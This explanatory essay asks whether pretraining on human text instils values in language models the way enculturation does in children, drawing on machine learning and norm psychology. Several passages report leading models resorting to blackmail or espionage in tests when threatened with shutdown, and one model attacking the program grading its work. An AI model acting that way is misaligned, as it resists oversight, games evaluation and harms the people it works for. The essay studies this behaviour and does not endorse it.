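# Does pretraining on human text give language models values the way a culture gives them to children?

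## What pretraining is and what enculturation is

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what is likely to come next in a text. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on top of that ability. The first and longest stage of making such a model is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, called its corpus. People wrote most of those documents, and much of what they wrote concerns how people ought to behave.

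Some writers compare pretraining with enculturation, the process by which a person growing up in a community acquires its beliefs, norms and values. They think a model can take on human values from text much as a child does from the people around it, even without the inborn drives, pleasures and pains that evolution gave the child. Whether the comparison holds depends on the details of both processes, and those of pretraining are less familiar.

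### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each point in a document, the model takes the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and spreads the rest over words such as "the" and "your".

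During training, the correct next token is already in the document, so nobody has to write out the answers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, describes the targets as the input text shifted by one position: after "The" the target is "sky", after "The sky" it is "is", and after "The sky is" it is "blue". This is usually called self-supervised learning.

The program scores each prediction with a number called the loss:

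loss = −ln p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually occurred. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The pretraining objective is to minimize the average loss over the corpus. Because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, the model with the lowest total loss also gives the whole corpus the highest probability.

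What actually changes in training is the model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that determine its scores. For each batch of text, a procedure called backpropagation works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter. The training program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope of the loss

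This is gradient descent, and pretraining consists of doing it over and over.

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Never let a guest leave hungry", and the model is predicting the word after "leave". For simplicity, assume only four words can come next. The model gives "early" a probability of 0.35, "alone" 0.30, "hungry" 0.25 and "happy" 0.10. The actual next word is "hungry", so the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats.

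Notes from the University of Toronto derive the slope of this kind of loss. For each candidate's score, the slope is the candidate's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the word that occurred and 0 for the others. The slope is therefore −0.75 for "hungry" and 0.35, 0.30 and 0.10 for the other three. The program updates by moving against the slope, so the score of "hungry" goes up and the other scores come down, with the most likely wrong answer's score coming down furthest.

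| Candidate | Probability before | Slope | Probability after one step of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 0.35 | +0.35 | 0.339 |
| alone | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.292 |
| hungry | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.270 |
| happy | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.099 |

The loss on this sentence falls from 1.39 to 1.31 nats. The table simplifies by adjusting the scores directly. A real model computes its scores from its parameters, so the program adjusts those instead. The same parameters also produce predictions about other sentences, so, as Raschka points out, an update from one context affects related ones. After training on enough sentences about guests, a model can sensibly finish one that appears nowhere in its corpus.

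The average slope is zero only when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, so the objective favours a model that reproduces them. If the corpus followed "Never let a guest leave" with "hungry" six times in ten and with "early" the other four, the slope would average zero at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The calculation does not depend on whether the sentence is true or the advice is kind. If the author had written "Never let a guest leave happy", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "happy".

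Many kinds of knowledge help a model predict text. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model that does well at predicting the end of "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic, and one that does well at predicting the author of *A Room of One's Own* has learned a fact about Virginia Woolf. A model can also learn unwelcome associations. In their last example, a model that is trained on many sentences beginning "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men.

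### Base models and post-training

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Given a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program picks one (often by a weighted random draw), adds it to the text and repeats. The resulting continuation may be an answer if the prompt looks like the kind of document in which an answer comes next. Raschka gives the example of "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", which a base model may well complete correctly, while a less familiar request with several conditions on the format may get erratic results.

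*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which discusses how AI assistants come to behave as they do, includes a story continued by the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda wants a job reference from her former colleague David, who is secretly after the same job. In the model's continuation, David looks after himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. Writing this takes some grasp of what David wants and what Linda expects of him. It also describes only what a character in such a story might do, and nobody had instructed the model to say what David should have done.

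Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example requests paired with good responses, which Jurafsky and Martin call instruction tuning. They then train it further using human or AI ratings of its responses, or rewards for solving tasks. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, which makes actions more or less likely depending on the reward that follows them. According to Raschka, these stages mainly change how a model's pretrained capabilities are selected and presented, though they can also add some narrow knowledge or skills. Public assistants have been through both pretraining and post-training, so we cannot tell from their good manners alone what pretraining contributed.

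### Enculturation

The word "enculturation" is usually credited to the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits, which seems more or less right. Merriam-Webster's *enculturation* entry dates the first known use to 1948 and says that Herskovits "promulgated, if not introduced" the word in his book *Man and His Works*. *「文化化」の構造と機能*, a Japanese review of the concept by Hamaguchi (浜口), calls that book the first use without qualification, but dates it to 1947. The idea is older, since J. R. Kantor's *An Outline of Social Psychology* (1929) used "culturalization" for the way a person takes on the manners, ideals and habits of particular groups.

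In *Les bases de l'anthropologie culturelle*, the French version of his book, Herskovits (1950) uses "enculturation" for the kinds of learning that set humans apart from other creatures and give each person some command of their own culture. He describes it as conscious or unconscious conditioning within limits set by custom. It begins with eating, sleeping, speaking and keeping clean, and continues until death. Small children have little say in it. Adults instil the moral code through reward and punishment, and children pick up gestures and the rhythms of speech by imitation. As people grow older, they increasingly choose what to accept or reject. Herskovits concludes that enculturation in childhood keeps a culture stable, while enculturation in adulthood helps to change it. That division is probably too neat. Hamaguchi reports the educational theorist Theodore Brameld's objection that children's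 learning is already partly critical and creative.

Deliberate teaching is often a small part of enculturation. Parents tell children to say thank you, but few explain how close to stand to a stranger or how loudly to talk on a bus, and children work these things out anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that intentional teaching sometimes helps newcomers learn a community's rules, but that they can also learn without it.

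Culture, in the encyclopedia's definition, is information that passes between people through behaviour rather than genes. A baby born in Osaka and raised in Lagos grows up with the table manners of Lagos. Herskovits argued that any human being can master any part of any culture, given the chance to learn it. The ability to learn norms may still be partly inborn, and researchers disagree about how much.

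Many authors use "socialization" to mean the same thing as "enculturation", and those who separate the two words do so in different ways. Herskovits used "socialization" for the process by which an individual fits into a group, which other social animals also go through. According to Hamaguchi, Margaret Mead used "socialization" for the demands that all human societies make of their young, and "enculturation" for the actual learning of one particular culture.

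### Norms, values, and three claims about a learner

A norm is a standard of behaviour that a community follows, enforces and talks about. Enforcement separates a norm from a shared habit. Most people put up an umbrella when it rains, but nobody thinks worse of someone who doesn't. In a community with a norm of hospitality, someone who sends a guest away hungry can expect consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists consequences for breaking norms that range from correction and gossip through ostracism to physical violence. Norms need not be written down, and many apply only to certain people, such as hosts.

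A value is something that a person or system treats as worth pursuing or protecting across many situations. "Feed your guests" is a norm, whereas caring about the comfort of strangers is a value, because it would also affect how someone acts on a train or in a hospital, where no rule about guests applies. A host can follow the norm without holding the value, feeding guests only for fear of gossip, and a person who cares about strangers may break a local norm of treating them badly.

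People often say that someone "has" a norm, and this can mean at least three things.

In the weakest sense of acquiring a norm, the learner knows it. An anthropologist can describe a village's rules of hospitality and predict who will be blamed for what without intending to live by them.

A stronger claim is that the learner *acts on* it. A traveller staying in the village may follow every rule because offending the hosts would be awkward or dangerous, then may stop after going home.

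The strongest is that the learner is *committed to* the norm, meaning that the learner is motivated to follow it even when doing so requires a sacrifice and nobody is watching. A committed host shares the last of the food with a guest who will never tell anyone, and probably thinks less of a neighbour who would not. Psychologists call the step from knowing a norm to being motivated by it internalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes people who comply with a norm for its own sake from people who comply to avoid punishment, and adds that some behaviour has both motives.

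Self-reports are an unreliable guide here. The encyclopedia describes a man who sincerely endorses feminism and wants to lose his sexist expectations, but still catches himself judging women by them and feeling an urge to enforce them.

The same three claims can be made about a language model, and each needs different evidence. If a model gives "hungry" a high probability after "Never let a guest leave", that is evidence that it knows the norm. Testing whether it acts on the norm would mean putting it in a position like the host's, such as running the front desk of a hotel, and observing how it treats guests. Commitment would need a harder test, in which treating the guest well conflicts with something else that the model's instructions or rewards favour.

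### A child and a model in pretraining

Pretraining and enculturation involve vastly different amounts of language. *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides by Wollowski (2025), describes C4, an older public corpus of 156 billion tokens of English web text. Its makers filtered out duplicates, computer code and sentences containing words on a list of offensive terms, so even a corpus scraped from the web reflects human choices. Clawdemy's *Pretraining*, a lesson on a course website, reports that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the later Llama 4 Scout on roughly 40 trillion.

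As a rough estimate, a child who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 18 years takes in about 130 million words. If we count a token as roughly one word, C4 is about 1,000 times as large, and Llama 3's training text is about 100,000 times as large.

| | A child growing up | A model in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | People nearby, what they do as well as what they say; later also reading and other media | A filtered corpus of documents, much of it from the web |
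| Amount of data | About 130 million words by age 18, on the assumption above | 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, according to Clawdemy |
| Whether the learner acts | Yes, from birth, and its actions change what happens next | It outputs probabilities; the next token in the document stays the same whatever it predicts |
| Who responds | Parents, other children and strangers, who may praise, correct, punish or ignore | No person; the training program computes a loss and adjusts the parameters |
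| What the learner needs | Food, sleep, warmth, care, and acceptance by other people | Hardware and electricity, which the developer supplies whatever the model predicts |

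## The argument that models take in norms as children take in culture

Nobody praises or scolds a model during pretraining. Some writers still expect it to come out with something like human norms, because of what people put into the text it learns to predict. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. People learn much of what they value from other people. Their genes do not fix it.
2. They put what they have learned into writing, often without meaning to.
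3. A model has to represent those norms and values in order to predict the writing well.
4. A model acts by continuing text, so what it represents shapes what it does.
5. A pretrained model therefore starts out with human norms, before any post-training.

In the April 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?*, the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with philosophy and AI, makes this argument in full. It calls what pretraining provides a "normative prior", meaning a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how ideas such as help and harm fit together. On this view, post-training selects from the prior and does not have to create good conduct from nothing.

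### What would make each step false

The first premise would be false if children adopted as babies grew up with the values of their birth parents' society instead of those of the people who raised them. Nobody expects this of table manners, but for deeper moral attitudes the main evidence is how much societies differ. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, list honour killing, infanticide and caste among the practices that some societies have justified morally and others condemn. They also think that any morality has to build on a biological capacity for suffering that all humans share, so "much of what people value" is a safer claim than "all". The premise leaves open how the learning happens. A child might learn the whole content of a norm from other people and still need inborn drives to care about it.

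The second premise fails if people never write down the norms that matter most, and they seldom state the rules they take for granted. But an unstated norm can still leave traces in text. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of how models reflect the values of different cultures, notes that values are often so familiar that people no longer notice them, but that they still show in which words people put together. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a Reddit post saying that taxes are dumb. The post contains no moral philosophy, but millions of posts like it show what people complain about and how others reply.

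A model that predicted text about conduct from shallow word associations alone, such as "stole" appearing near "arrested", would be a counterexample to the third premise. The Cosmos Institute doubts that such a model could predict well, because the meaning of many utterances depends on norms. Someone who makes an excuse accepts a standard and pleads an exception to it, so predicting the reply takes some grasp of the standard. The essay also cites a March 2026 comparison of how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with repeated rounds, where people reward and punish each other's earlier moves, the base models predicted human play better by nearly 10 to 1. The post-trained models did better in single-round games. This suggests that pretraining captures how people reciprocate and retaliate.

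It would count against the fourth premise if researchers could turn a model's representation of honesty up or down without changing its behaviour. The nearest actual experiment, which the Cosmos Institute also describes, had the opposite result. Anthropic found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to situations a person would find emotional. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. Anthropic traces these patterns largely to the pretraining data, so a representation that comes from human text can change what a model does. But the premise doesn't establish that a representation of honesty will make a model more honest. A model can also use it to deceive, just as a novelist needs a clear idea of honesty to write a convincing liar.

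It doesn't easily follow that models get values from pretraining as children get them from a culture. That conclusion would be false if a base model, given a situation with no hint of what sort of character is acting, broke norms about as often as it kept them. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), which proposes building chosen values into the training data from the first token, describes ordinary pretraining as producing a chaotic blend of perspectives with no commitment to any of them. *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, which argues that training data and procedure matter more than a model's design, still concedes that base models are "pretty alien". Under the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, pretraining supplies many characters and post-training selects one.

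There is better evidence for the weaker claim that the corpus affects how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. They conclude that such text makes a model more likely to behave in the way it describes. But this also means that a different corpus would have given the model different tendencies.

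### Millidge's account of human values

Beren Millidge, whose background is in neuroscience and machine learning, made the fullest version of the argument in 2023. He thinks human values are mainly linguistic concepts that are only loosely connected to innate drives such as hunger. People learn these concepts, in his view, by unsupervised prediction, much as a language model learns from text. By "linguistic" he means abstract ideas that language shapes and passes on, more than the words themselves.

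In his account, the sensory and language areas of the cortex learn to predict what a person will see and hear, and in doing so build a model of the world. The basal ganglia learn by reinforcement from food, warmth and other basic rewards. The prefrontal cortex draws on both to make plans.

Basic rewards give a hungry person plenty of guidance but give much less to someone who is fed, warm and safe, who still has to decide what to do all day. Millidge thinks that such a person decides by asking what one *should* do. The answer comes from the person's model of the world, and most of what that model contains about such questions comes from the surrounding culture.

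For example, a child might hear adults praise generous hosts and criticise mean ones, and so form a concept of hospitality that is close to the concept of good. Millidge describes two ways this concept can then affect behaviour. First, as an adult, the child can plan by imagining what a good host would do. Second, the cortex sends signals to the areas that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, so being a good host can become rewarding in itself. Ordinary reinforcement then builds habits of good hosting.

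Reward that attaches to one concept can spread to related concepts. Millidge uses this to explain why people who agree with a political camp on one issue tend to adopt its position on unrelated issues, and why propaganda works by mere repetition. His account also makes sense of why people hold values that contradict each other, act against values they profess, and sometimes change their values after reading a book or moving to a new place. All this would be odd if people were pursuing a fixed set of inborn goals.

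This implies that a system trained on human writing should form human-like concepts of value. Millidge thought the models of 2023 already had sophisticated ones, but he considered forming them the easiest of four problems. Developers would still have to get the system to pursue those concepts, keep them intact under pressure, and preserve them as the system changed itself. He was most uncertain about getting the system to pursue them, which he expected reinforcement learning to do.

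The fullest version of the argument does not include the claim that prediction alone is enough. In Millidge's account of people, a concept learned by prediction motivates them only through its associations until they use it in planning or link it to reward. A base model has the concepts and may have something like the planning route, since a user can prompt it for what a good host would do, but it has nothing that corresponds to the dopamine system.

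Millidge warned that much of this was speculative and almost certainly wrong in places. The most doubtful part is the claim that innate drives become mostly inactive once people are comfortable. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, objected that impressing one's friends is as basic a reward as eating. Millidge agreed that gaining status is rewarding even for the well fed, but maintained that people pursue it through learned ideas. If that concession is right, culture determines what earns a person esteem, but an inborn wish for esteem provides much of the motivation. A model could then learn everything culture contributes and still lack that motivation.

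### Whether training resembles learning

In the same year, Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, made the more general claim that human values form by a fairly simple process, on principles not very different from those of deep learning, the method used to train large neural networks such as language models. Engineers tried many ways of building capable systems, and the most successful used mostly self-supervised prediction with some reinforcement learning. Pope believes the brain uses the same method, even though most of the engineers were not trying to imitate the brain.

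Pope's own explanations rely heavily on reinforcement. On his account, people like ice cream because evolution gave them circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits produce reward, which makes the person more inclined to seek it out again. Without the reward, the preference would not form. Pope is therefore comparing a human upbringing with all of a model's training, including post-training, so the comparison can be right even if pretraining alone produces no values.

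Pope also argues that developers can instil a behaviour more easily when the training data contain many examples of it. The written record is full of people acting on human values, but it contains almost no examples of anyone duplicating a strawberry cell by cell, a task that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had used to illustrate how hard it is to give an AI a precise goal. If Pope is right, ordinary decency should be among the easier things to teach a language model. That would help developers in post-training, but it doesn't show that the model is already decent beforehand.

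Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar comparison in reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect AI trained by current methods to end up with alien preferences. The essay's main argument concerns gradient descent rather than training on human data. Evolution can select only among genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network directly, somewhat as learning adjusts the connections in a brain, so Barnett and colleagues expect its results to be more predictable than evolution's. The essay's line about models learning from the internet to imitate humans is a quotation from Yudkowsky and Soares, who use it to explain why a chatbot's friendly tone proves little about what goes on inside it.

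Barnett and colleagues give the example of a child surrounded by people who all regard lending money at interest as immoral. They say the child will almost certainly grow up to think so too. That may be true, but a web corpus lacks this agreement. It contains condemnations of usury, textbooks on banking and advertisements for loans, and a model lowers its loss by predicting all three. A closer comparison would be a child who grew up among people with every opinion about lending and had to learn to predict what any of them would say.

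In *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) describe the training of a language model as very fast evolution in an environment of pure text, and reject the comparison with learning. On this view, a pretrained model is more like a creature with instincts than a child with an upbringing. Most of the five-step argument could still hold, because its claims about what text contains and what prediction requires don't depend on models resembling children. But we could no longer safely infer that models trained on a culture must come to hold its norms because children raised in it do.

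### Knowing norms, acting on them and holding them

The claim that a pretrained model "starts with human norms" is ambiguous in the same way as the claim that a person has a norm. It could mean, from weakest to strongest, that the model knows human norms, that it also tends to act on them by default, or that it is committed to them.

The weak version has good support. *Alignment is proven tractable*, an essay on how language models changed the debate about AI risk, points out that discussion before about 2022 assumed nobody could convey their values to a computer. People now can to some extent, so the essay calls the problem tractable but not solved. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, gave models moral choices and found that the models tended to agree with human judgement in clear cases. In ambiguous cases most models were uncertain, but a few large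 proprietary ones shared definite preferences, which may come from post-training.

The Cosmos Institute defends something close to the middle version. It accepts that anyone can easily steer a base model into producing vile text, and claims only that the model's most likely unsteered output reflects the cooperative habits of human communication. It names two observations that would prove it wrong. One is that base models' tendency toward human behaviour does not vary with the framing of the prompt. This test is too easy, because a model that had only learned what the norms are, and could imitate good or bad characters on request, would also pass it.

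The other observation that would count against the theory is post-training working just as well on a system that has never been exposed to any human-made data, whether language, demonstrations or ratings. Nobody expects to see this, because such a system could hardly understand an instruction. A more useful test would give base models many everyday situations with no clues about anyone's character, and measure how often the continuation follows the relevant norm. That rate would need to be compared with how often people follow the norm in similar documents, since a model may simply be reproducing what it has read.

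The essay predicts that if good conduct comes partly from pretraining, larger models should behave better even without extra post-training, because they have learned richer representations of human norms. This prediction could distinguish the essay's view from the alternative, but the evidence so far is hard to interpret because newer assistants usually differ from older ones in data and post-training as well as size. The essay acknowledges that any of these differences could explain an improvement.

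The Cosmos Institute itself raises the main objection to the strong version, that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not a saint. It answers that a model containing the whole range of human evaluation has what post-training needs to work. That may well be true, but it supports the weak version, because it gives no reason to think that the model prefers either role.

### Why "human" does not mean "good"

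In simulated scenarios, many leading models have resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when they faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. Some did so after acknowledging the ethical rules against it. Sornette and colleagues think the models were reproducing something they had learned from the record of human social life, while some observers saw the emergence of an alien mind.

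The argument starts from the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people deal with each other in four basic ways. In communal sharing, people treat themselves as one group and don't keep track of who owes what. In authority ranking, subordinates defer to superiors, who owe them protection in return. In equality matching, people keep things even by taking turns, returning favours and sometimes taking revenge. In market pricing, people deal with each other according to ratios, such as prices and wages.

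Human writing contains all four. Sornette and colleagues think that cooperation dominates because most everyday dealings are stable and people expect to meet again, and that this makes models helpful by default. Where one side has far more power or information, people often strike harsher deals. Blackmail, in this analysis, combines the coercion of authority with the setting of a price, since the blackmailer sells silence. It lies at the end of a continuum that includes ultimatums, debt traps and treaties imposed on weaker states. When a test gives a model a damaging secret, an opponent and a threat of shutdown, coercion is one of the continuations that human writing makes likely. On this view, post-training makes the cooperative patterns more prominent but doesn't remove the others.

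This explanation is plausible but so far unproven. Sornette and colleagues don't trace any model's blackmail to particular documents, or measure how often people in the corpus use such leverage when they have it. Most people who discover a colleague's secret presumably do nothing, but novelists and journalists have little reason to write about that. The blackmail could also come from reinforcement learning, if rewarding a model for reaching goals teaches it to be ruthless. Running the same scenarios on base models, and varying how much leverage the model has, would help distinguish these explanations.

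The argument also depends on distinguishing norms from practices. A corpus records blackmail along with the outrage and prison sentences that it provokes, and a model needs to learn about all of them to predict the text. It is therefore true but incomplete to say that models learn human norms, because they also learn how people violate those norms, through the same process.

Others find the human character of these failures reassuring. Barnett and colleagues call the worst behaviour of current models "distinctly human, not alien" and stress that it is rare. The Cosmos Institute compares Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that, after a rejection, attacked the program grading its work, to a desperate professional taking shortcuts. It suggests familiar remedies such as clearer instructions and better review. Those remedies may help, but Sornette and colleagues point out that institutions, delays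 and limited reach normally restrain human ruthlessness, and a model that works at great speed and scale escapes many of these limits. The same fault is therefore more serious in a system with millions of users than in one employee.

Even the good norms that models inherit can conflict. Sornette and colleagues recall that during the COVID-19 pandemic, refusing to share one's health data or movements quickly went from being seen as principled to being seen as irresponsible in many democracies. Text from both periods is now available for training. Developers could try to select only the norms they approve of, but Sornette and colleagues expect a model trained this way to be brittle and unprepared for the situations in which judgement matters most. They offer no experimental evidence for this, and the results of Tice and colleagues suggest that careful selection can do some good.

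## How people acquire norms: inborn machinery or culturally built skills

Most researchers who study how people acquire norms agree that the content comes from other people. A child learns from the community whether cousins may marry or who should wear a hat. Researchers disagree about how much the child has to be born with to learn such things. Some think evolution gave humans mental machinery specifically for norms. Others think children start with the same abilities they use to learn everything else, and build the rest with other people's help. The dispute matters for the comparison with language models because a model begins pretraining with a general-purpose learning procedure and nothing made specifically for norms.

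There are two main theories of norm psychology, the mental processes by which people learn, follow and enforce norms. Both come from research on cultural evolution, which studies how a population's beliefs and practices change as people copy some of them more than others.

### A model with two inborn mechanisms

In their chapter *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006), the philosophers Sripada and Stich proposed that people have two inborn mechanisms, one that acquires norms and one that puts them into practice.

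Suppose a child grows up in a community where hosts must feed their guests. The acquisition mechanism detects signs that a norm exists, such as adults' remarks about a stingy neighbour. It then infers what the norm requires and passes this to the second mechanism, which stores it in a "norm database". From then on, the second mechanism motivates the child to feed guests, detects when other people fail to, and motivates the child to punish them. The motivation to punish comes through emotions, chiefly anger but also contempt and disgust. Both mechanisms start working early in life and run automatically, though the acquisition mechanism may gradually shut down after adolescence.

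Sripada and Stich call the motives to comply with norms and to punish violators intrinsic, meaning that people want to do both as ends in themselves. They borrow examples of compliance from the economist Robert Frank, such as tipping at a highway restaurant one will never visit again and not littering on a lonely beach. They claim that intrinsic motivation is substantial, but allow that people sometimes break norms and may also have selfish motives for following them.

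The model doesn't fully explain how children recognise norms or what the database contains. Seeing someone punished can't be the only sign of a norm, because children learn some rules without seeing anyone break them. Spoken instruction probably helps. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards studied records of misbehaviour among Luo-speaking children in Kenya and toddlers at a school in New York State, and found that the children often received repeated instructions, commands and threats. The database might hold sentence-like rules, or memorable cases, such as keeping a deathbed promise, that people compare with new ones.

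Sripada and Stich also suspect that people keep "two sets of books", storing their considered moral beliefs separately from the norm database. This would explain why someone can sincerely revise a moral opinion and still react in the old way.

Some researchers doubt that any particular norm is inborn. An inborn norm should appear in every society, but even the best candidates have exceptions. Nearly all societies forbid sex within the nuclear family, yet brothers and sisters married openly in Egypt during the Roman period. Inborn machinery may still make some norms easier to learn than others, partly through biases in whom and what people copy.

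Joseph Henrich, Maciej Chudek and others have since developed the evolutionary side of this view. They think that norms began as learned behaviour and then changed human genes. Norms affected who survived and had children, so natural selection favoured people whose minds were better at learning and following them.

### The case for the inborn mechanisms

Sripada and Stich rely on four observations. Every known society has norms. Norms govern matters as important as food, sex and status. Children acquire them early and, without anyone teaching them to, become angry at people who break them. People follow and enforce norms even when they have nothing to gain.

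Their most detailed evidence for the last of these is a 2002 experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In it, 240 people played a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money and could keep them or invest them in a group project. For every unit that anyone invested, all four players received 0.4 units, so the group gained 1.6 units while the investor lost 0.6 overall. The payoffs for a single player were therefore:

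- if nobody invests: 20
- if everybody invests everything: 4 × 20 × 0.4 = 32
- if the other three invest everything and this player invests nothing: 20 + (3 × 20 × 0.4) = 44

In one version of the game, players could see what the others had invested and pay 1 unit to take 3 units away from any of them. Everybody was anonymous and the groups changed after each of the six rounds, so punishers couldn't benefit from a selfish player's better behaviour in later rounds or from a reputation for toughness. Even so, 84.3 percent of the players punished someone at least once, and 34.3 percent did so five times or more.

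This is good evidence that people will pay to punish unfairness, but much weaker evidence that they do so because of an inborn mechanism specific to norms. Adult participants have had decades of practice at rewarding and punishing other people, and the game can't separate what they were born with from what they have learned.

### Heyes's alternative

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, presses this kind of objection against all four observations. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, starts by changing what the theory has to explain. Sripada and Stich define a norm as a rule, but it is hard to say what a rule is when nobody has spoken it or written it down. If it is a sentence in the head, the definition has already assumed an answer to the question of how the mind handles norms. Heyes therefore defines normative behaviour by what people observably do:

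- **Compliance** is behaving in ways that one's group approves of and avoiding what it forbids.
- **Enforcement** is reacting well to other people's approved behaviour and badly to their forbidden behaviour.
- **Commentary** is saying what people ought or ought not to do.

Heyes thinks two kinds of mental process produce norm-related behaviour. Implicit processes are fast, automatic and unconscious. They are inborn, but they serve many purposes in many species, and none of them evolved for norms. Explicit processes are slower and conscious, and they use rules. They are specific to norms, but children learn them from other people, much as they learn to read. Heyes calls such a skill a "cognitive gadget".

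On this account, young children learn norms only through the implicit processes. A toddler gives away a toy, gets a hug, and becomes more likely to give again. The toddler learns to reach for things the same way, except that the reward is a toy. Watching another child get a hug for giving also makes the toddler more likely to give.

The child can then come to enjoy compliance for its own sake. Heyes gives the example of Victorian children, who had to stand when an adult entered the room. At first a child stands because adults respond with smiles and attention. After the sensation of standing up has been paired with those rewards many times, it becomes rewarding itself, and the child no longer needs the smiles. If this is right, ordinary reward learning can produce the intrinsic motivation that Sripada and Stich attribute to a special mechanism.

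Children's early enforcement of norms can be simpler still. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and usually find unexpected events unpleasant. Approved behaviour is mostly common behaviour, so children feel comfortable and act in a friendly way when they see it, but feel uneasy and act in an unfriendly way when they see something odd. They thereby reward people who follow norms and punish people who break them, without intending to or knowing that a norm exists.

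The explicit processes develop when children begin to represent what other people *expect* as well as what they do. Children build these processes from their growing abilities to reason and to think about other minds, mainly through conversation. Explicit thought also turns vague good and bad feelings into emotions such as guilt and shame, which make people less dependent on others to keep them following norms.

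Heyes cites several findings in support. Children tend to use words such as "must" and "should" more often if their parents do. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, the quality of moral discussions with parents and friends predicts how their comments on moral dilemmas develop. In a sample aged 5 to 86, scores on a standard test of moral reasoning rise steadily with years of formal education. These are correlations, however, and the genes parents pass on to their children could explain some of them. Heyes herself calls for studies that measure both genetic influences and conversation.

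The account is least developed on motivation. Two commentators, Birch and Theriault, objected that it had far too little about feeling and the pressure people feel to conform. Heyes agreed and explained that she had neglected these topics because they were not central to the theory she was replying to.

### Poverty and wealth

Heyes tests the two accounts by adapting an argument Noam Chomsky made about language. If children develop an ability before their surroundings have given them enough information to learn it, which is called "poverty of the stimulus", they must have inherited some of that information genetically. If their surroundings do provide enough information, which Heyes calls "wealth", the ability may come from learning.

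Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, distinguishes between learning *about* other people and learning *from* them. A child who finds out that grabbing a toy makes a playmate scream has learned about the playmate, as one might learn about a hot stove. A child who learns from someone acquires knowledge that the other person already had. Her example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. West African children learn from adults to make it safe by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it, and a child who experimented alone would probably die before discovering this method.

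Adults can pass on norms without meaning to. Heyes writes that they "leak" their attitudes through emotional reactions and casual remarks. For example, when Western parents talk about a picture book with their children, they mention fairness more often when explaining why people should help members of their own group than why they should help outsiders.

By this test, the four observations are weak evidence by themselves. Every society might have norms because every society faces similar problems of cooperation and solves them with the same general abilities. Norms are important, but so is reading, and nobody thinks evolution produced a mechanism for reading. Early development shows a poverty of the stimulus only if someone has checked what children could have learned by that age, and supporters of inborn mechanisms have rarely done so. Intrinsic motivation can be learned, as with the Victorian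 children.

The same standard applies to Heyes's account. Plenty of information in a child's surroundings shows that the child *could* have learned norms with general abilities, but it doesn't show that the child did. Heyes accepts this and asks for experiments that test the two explanations against each other.

Some of Heyes's evidence counts more directly against machinery dedicated to norms. People constantly mix up what is common with what is right. In one study, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". In another, adults saw examples of an invented hunting tool, a "stagnar", in different lengths, each rated for how good it was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar blended the lengths they had seen most often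 with the lengths rated best. A mechanism that evolved to pick out what a group requires should be better at ignoring what is merely frequent. Supporters of such machinery could reply that treating the common as right was usually safe for our ancestors, but Heyes thinks they would have to show when and why.

Brain research supports this conclusion. People learn which of two options a group prefers through the same dopamine-dependent process they use to learn which of two boxes earns more points.

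Heyes accepts that people are intrinsically motivated to punish. She doubts that games like Fehr and Gächter's show how strong the motive is, because players may want to please or impress the experimenters. In studies of everyday life in Western countries, people seldom make sacrifices to punish strangers when they are not the victims themselves and nobody is watching. Other animals may also share the motive. Rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight, and dominant chimpanzees punish those who steal their food.

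### Children who correct a puppet

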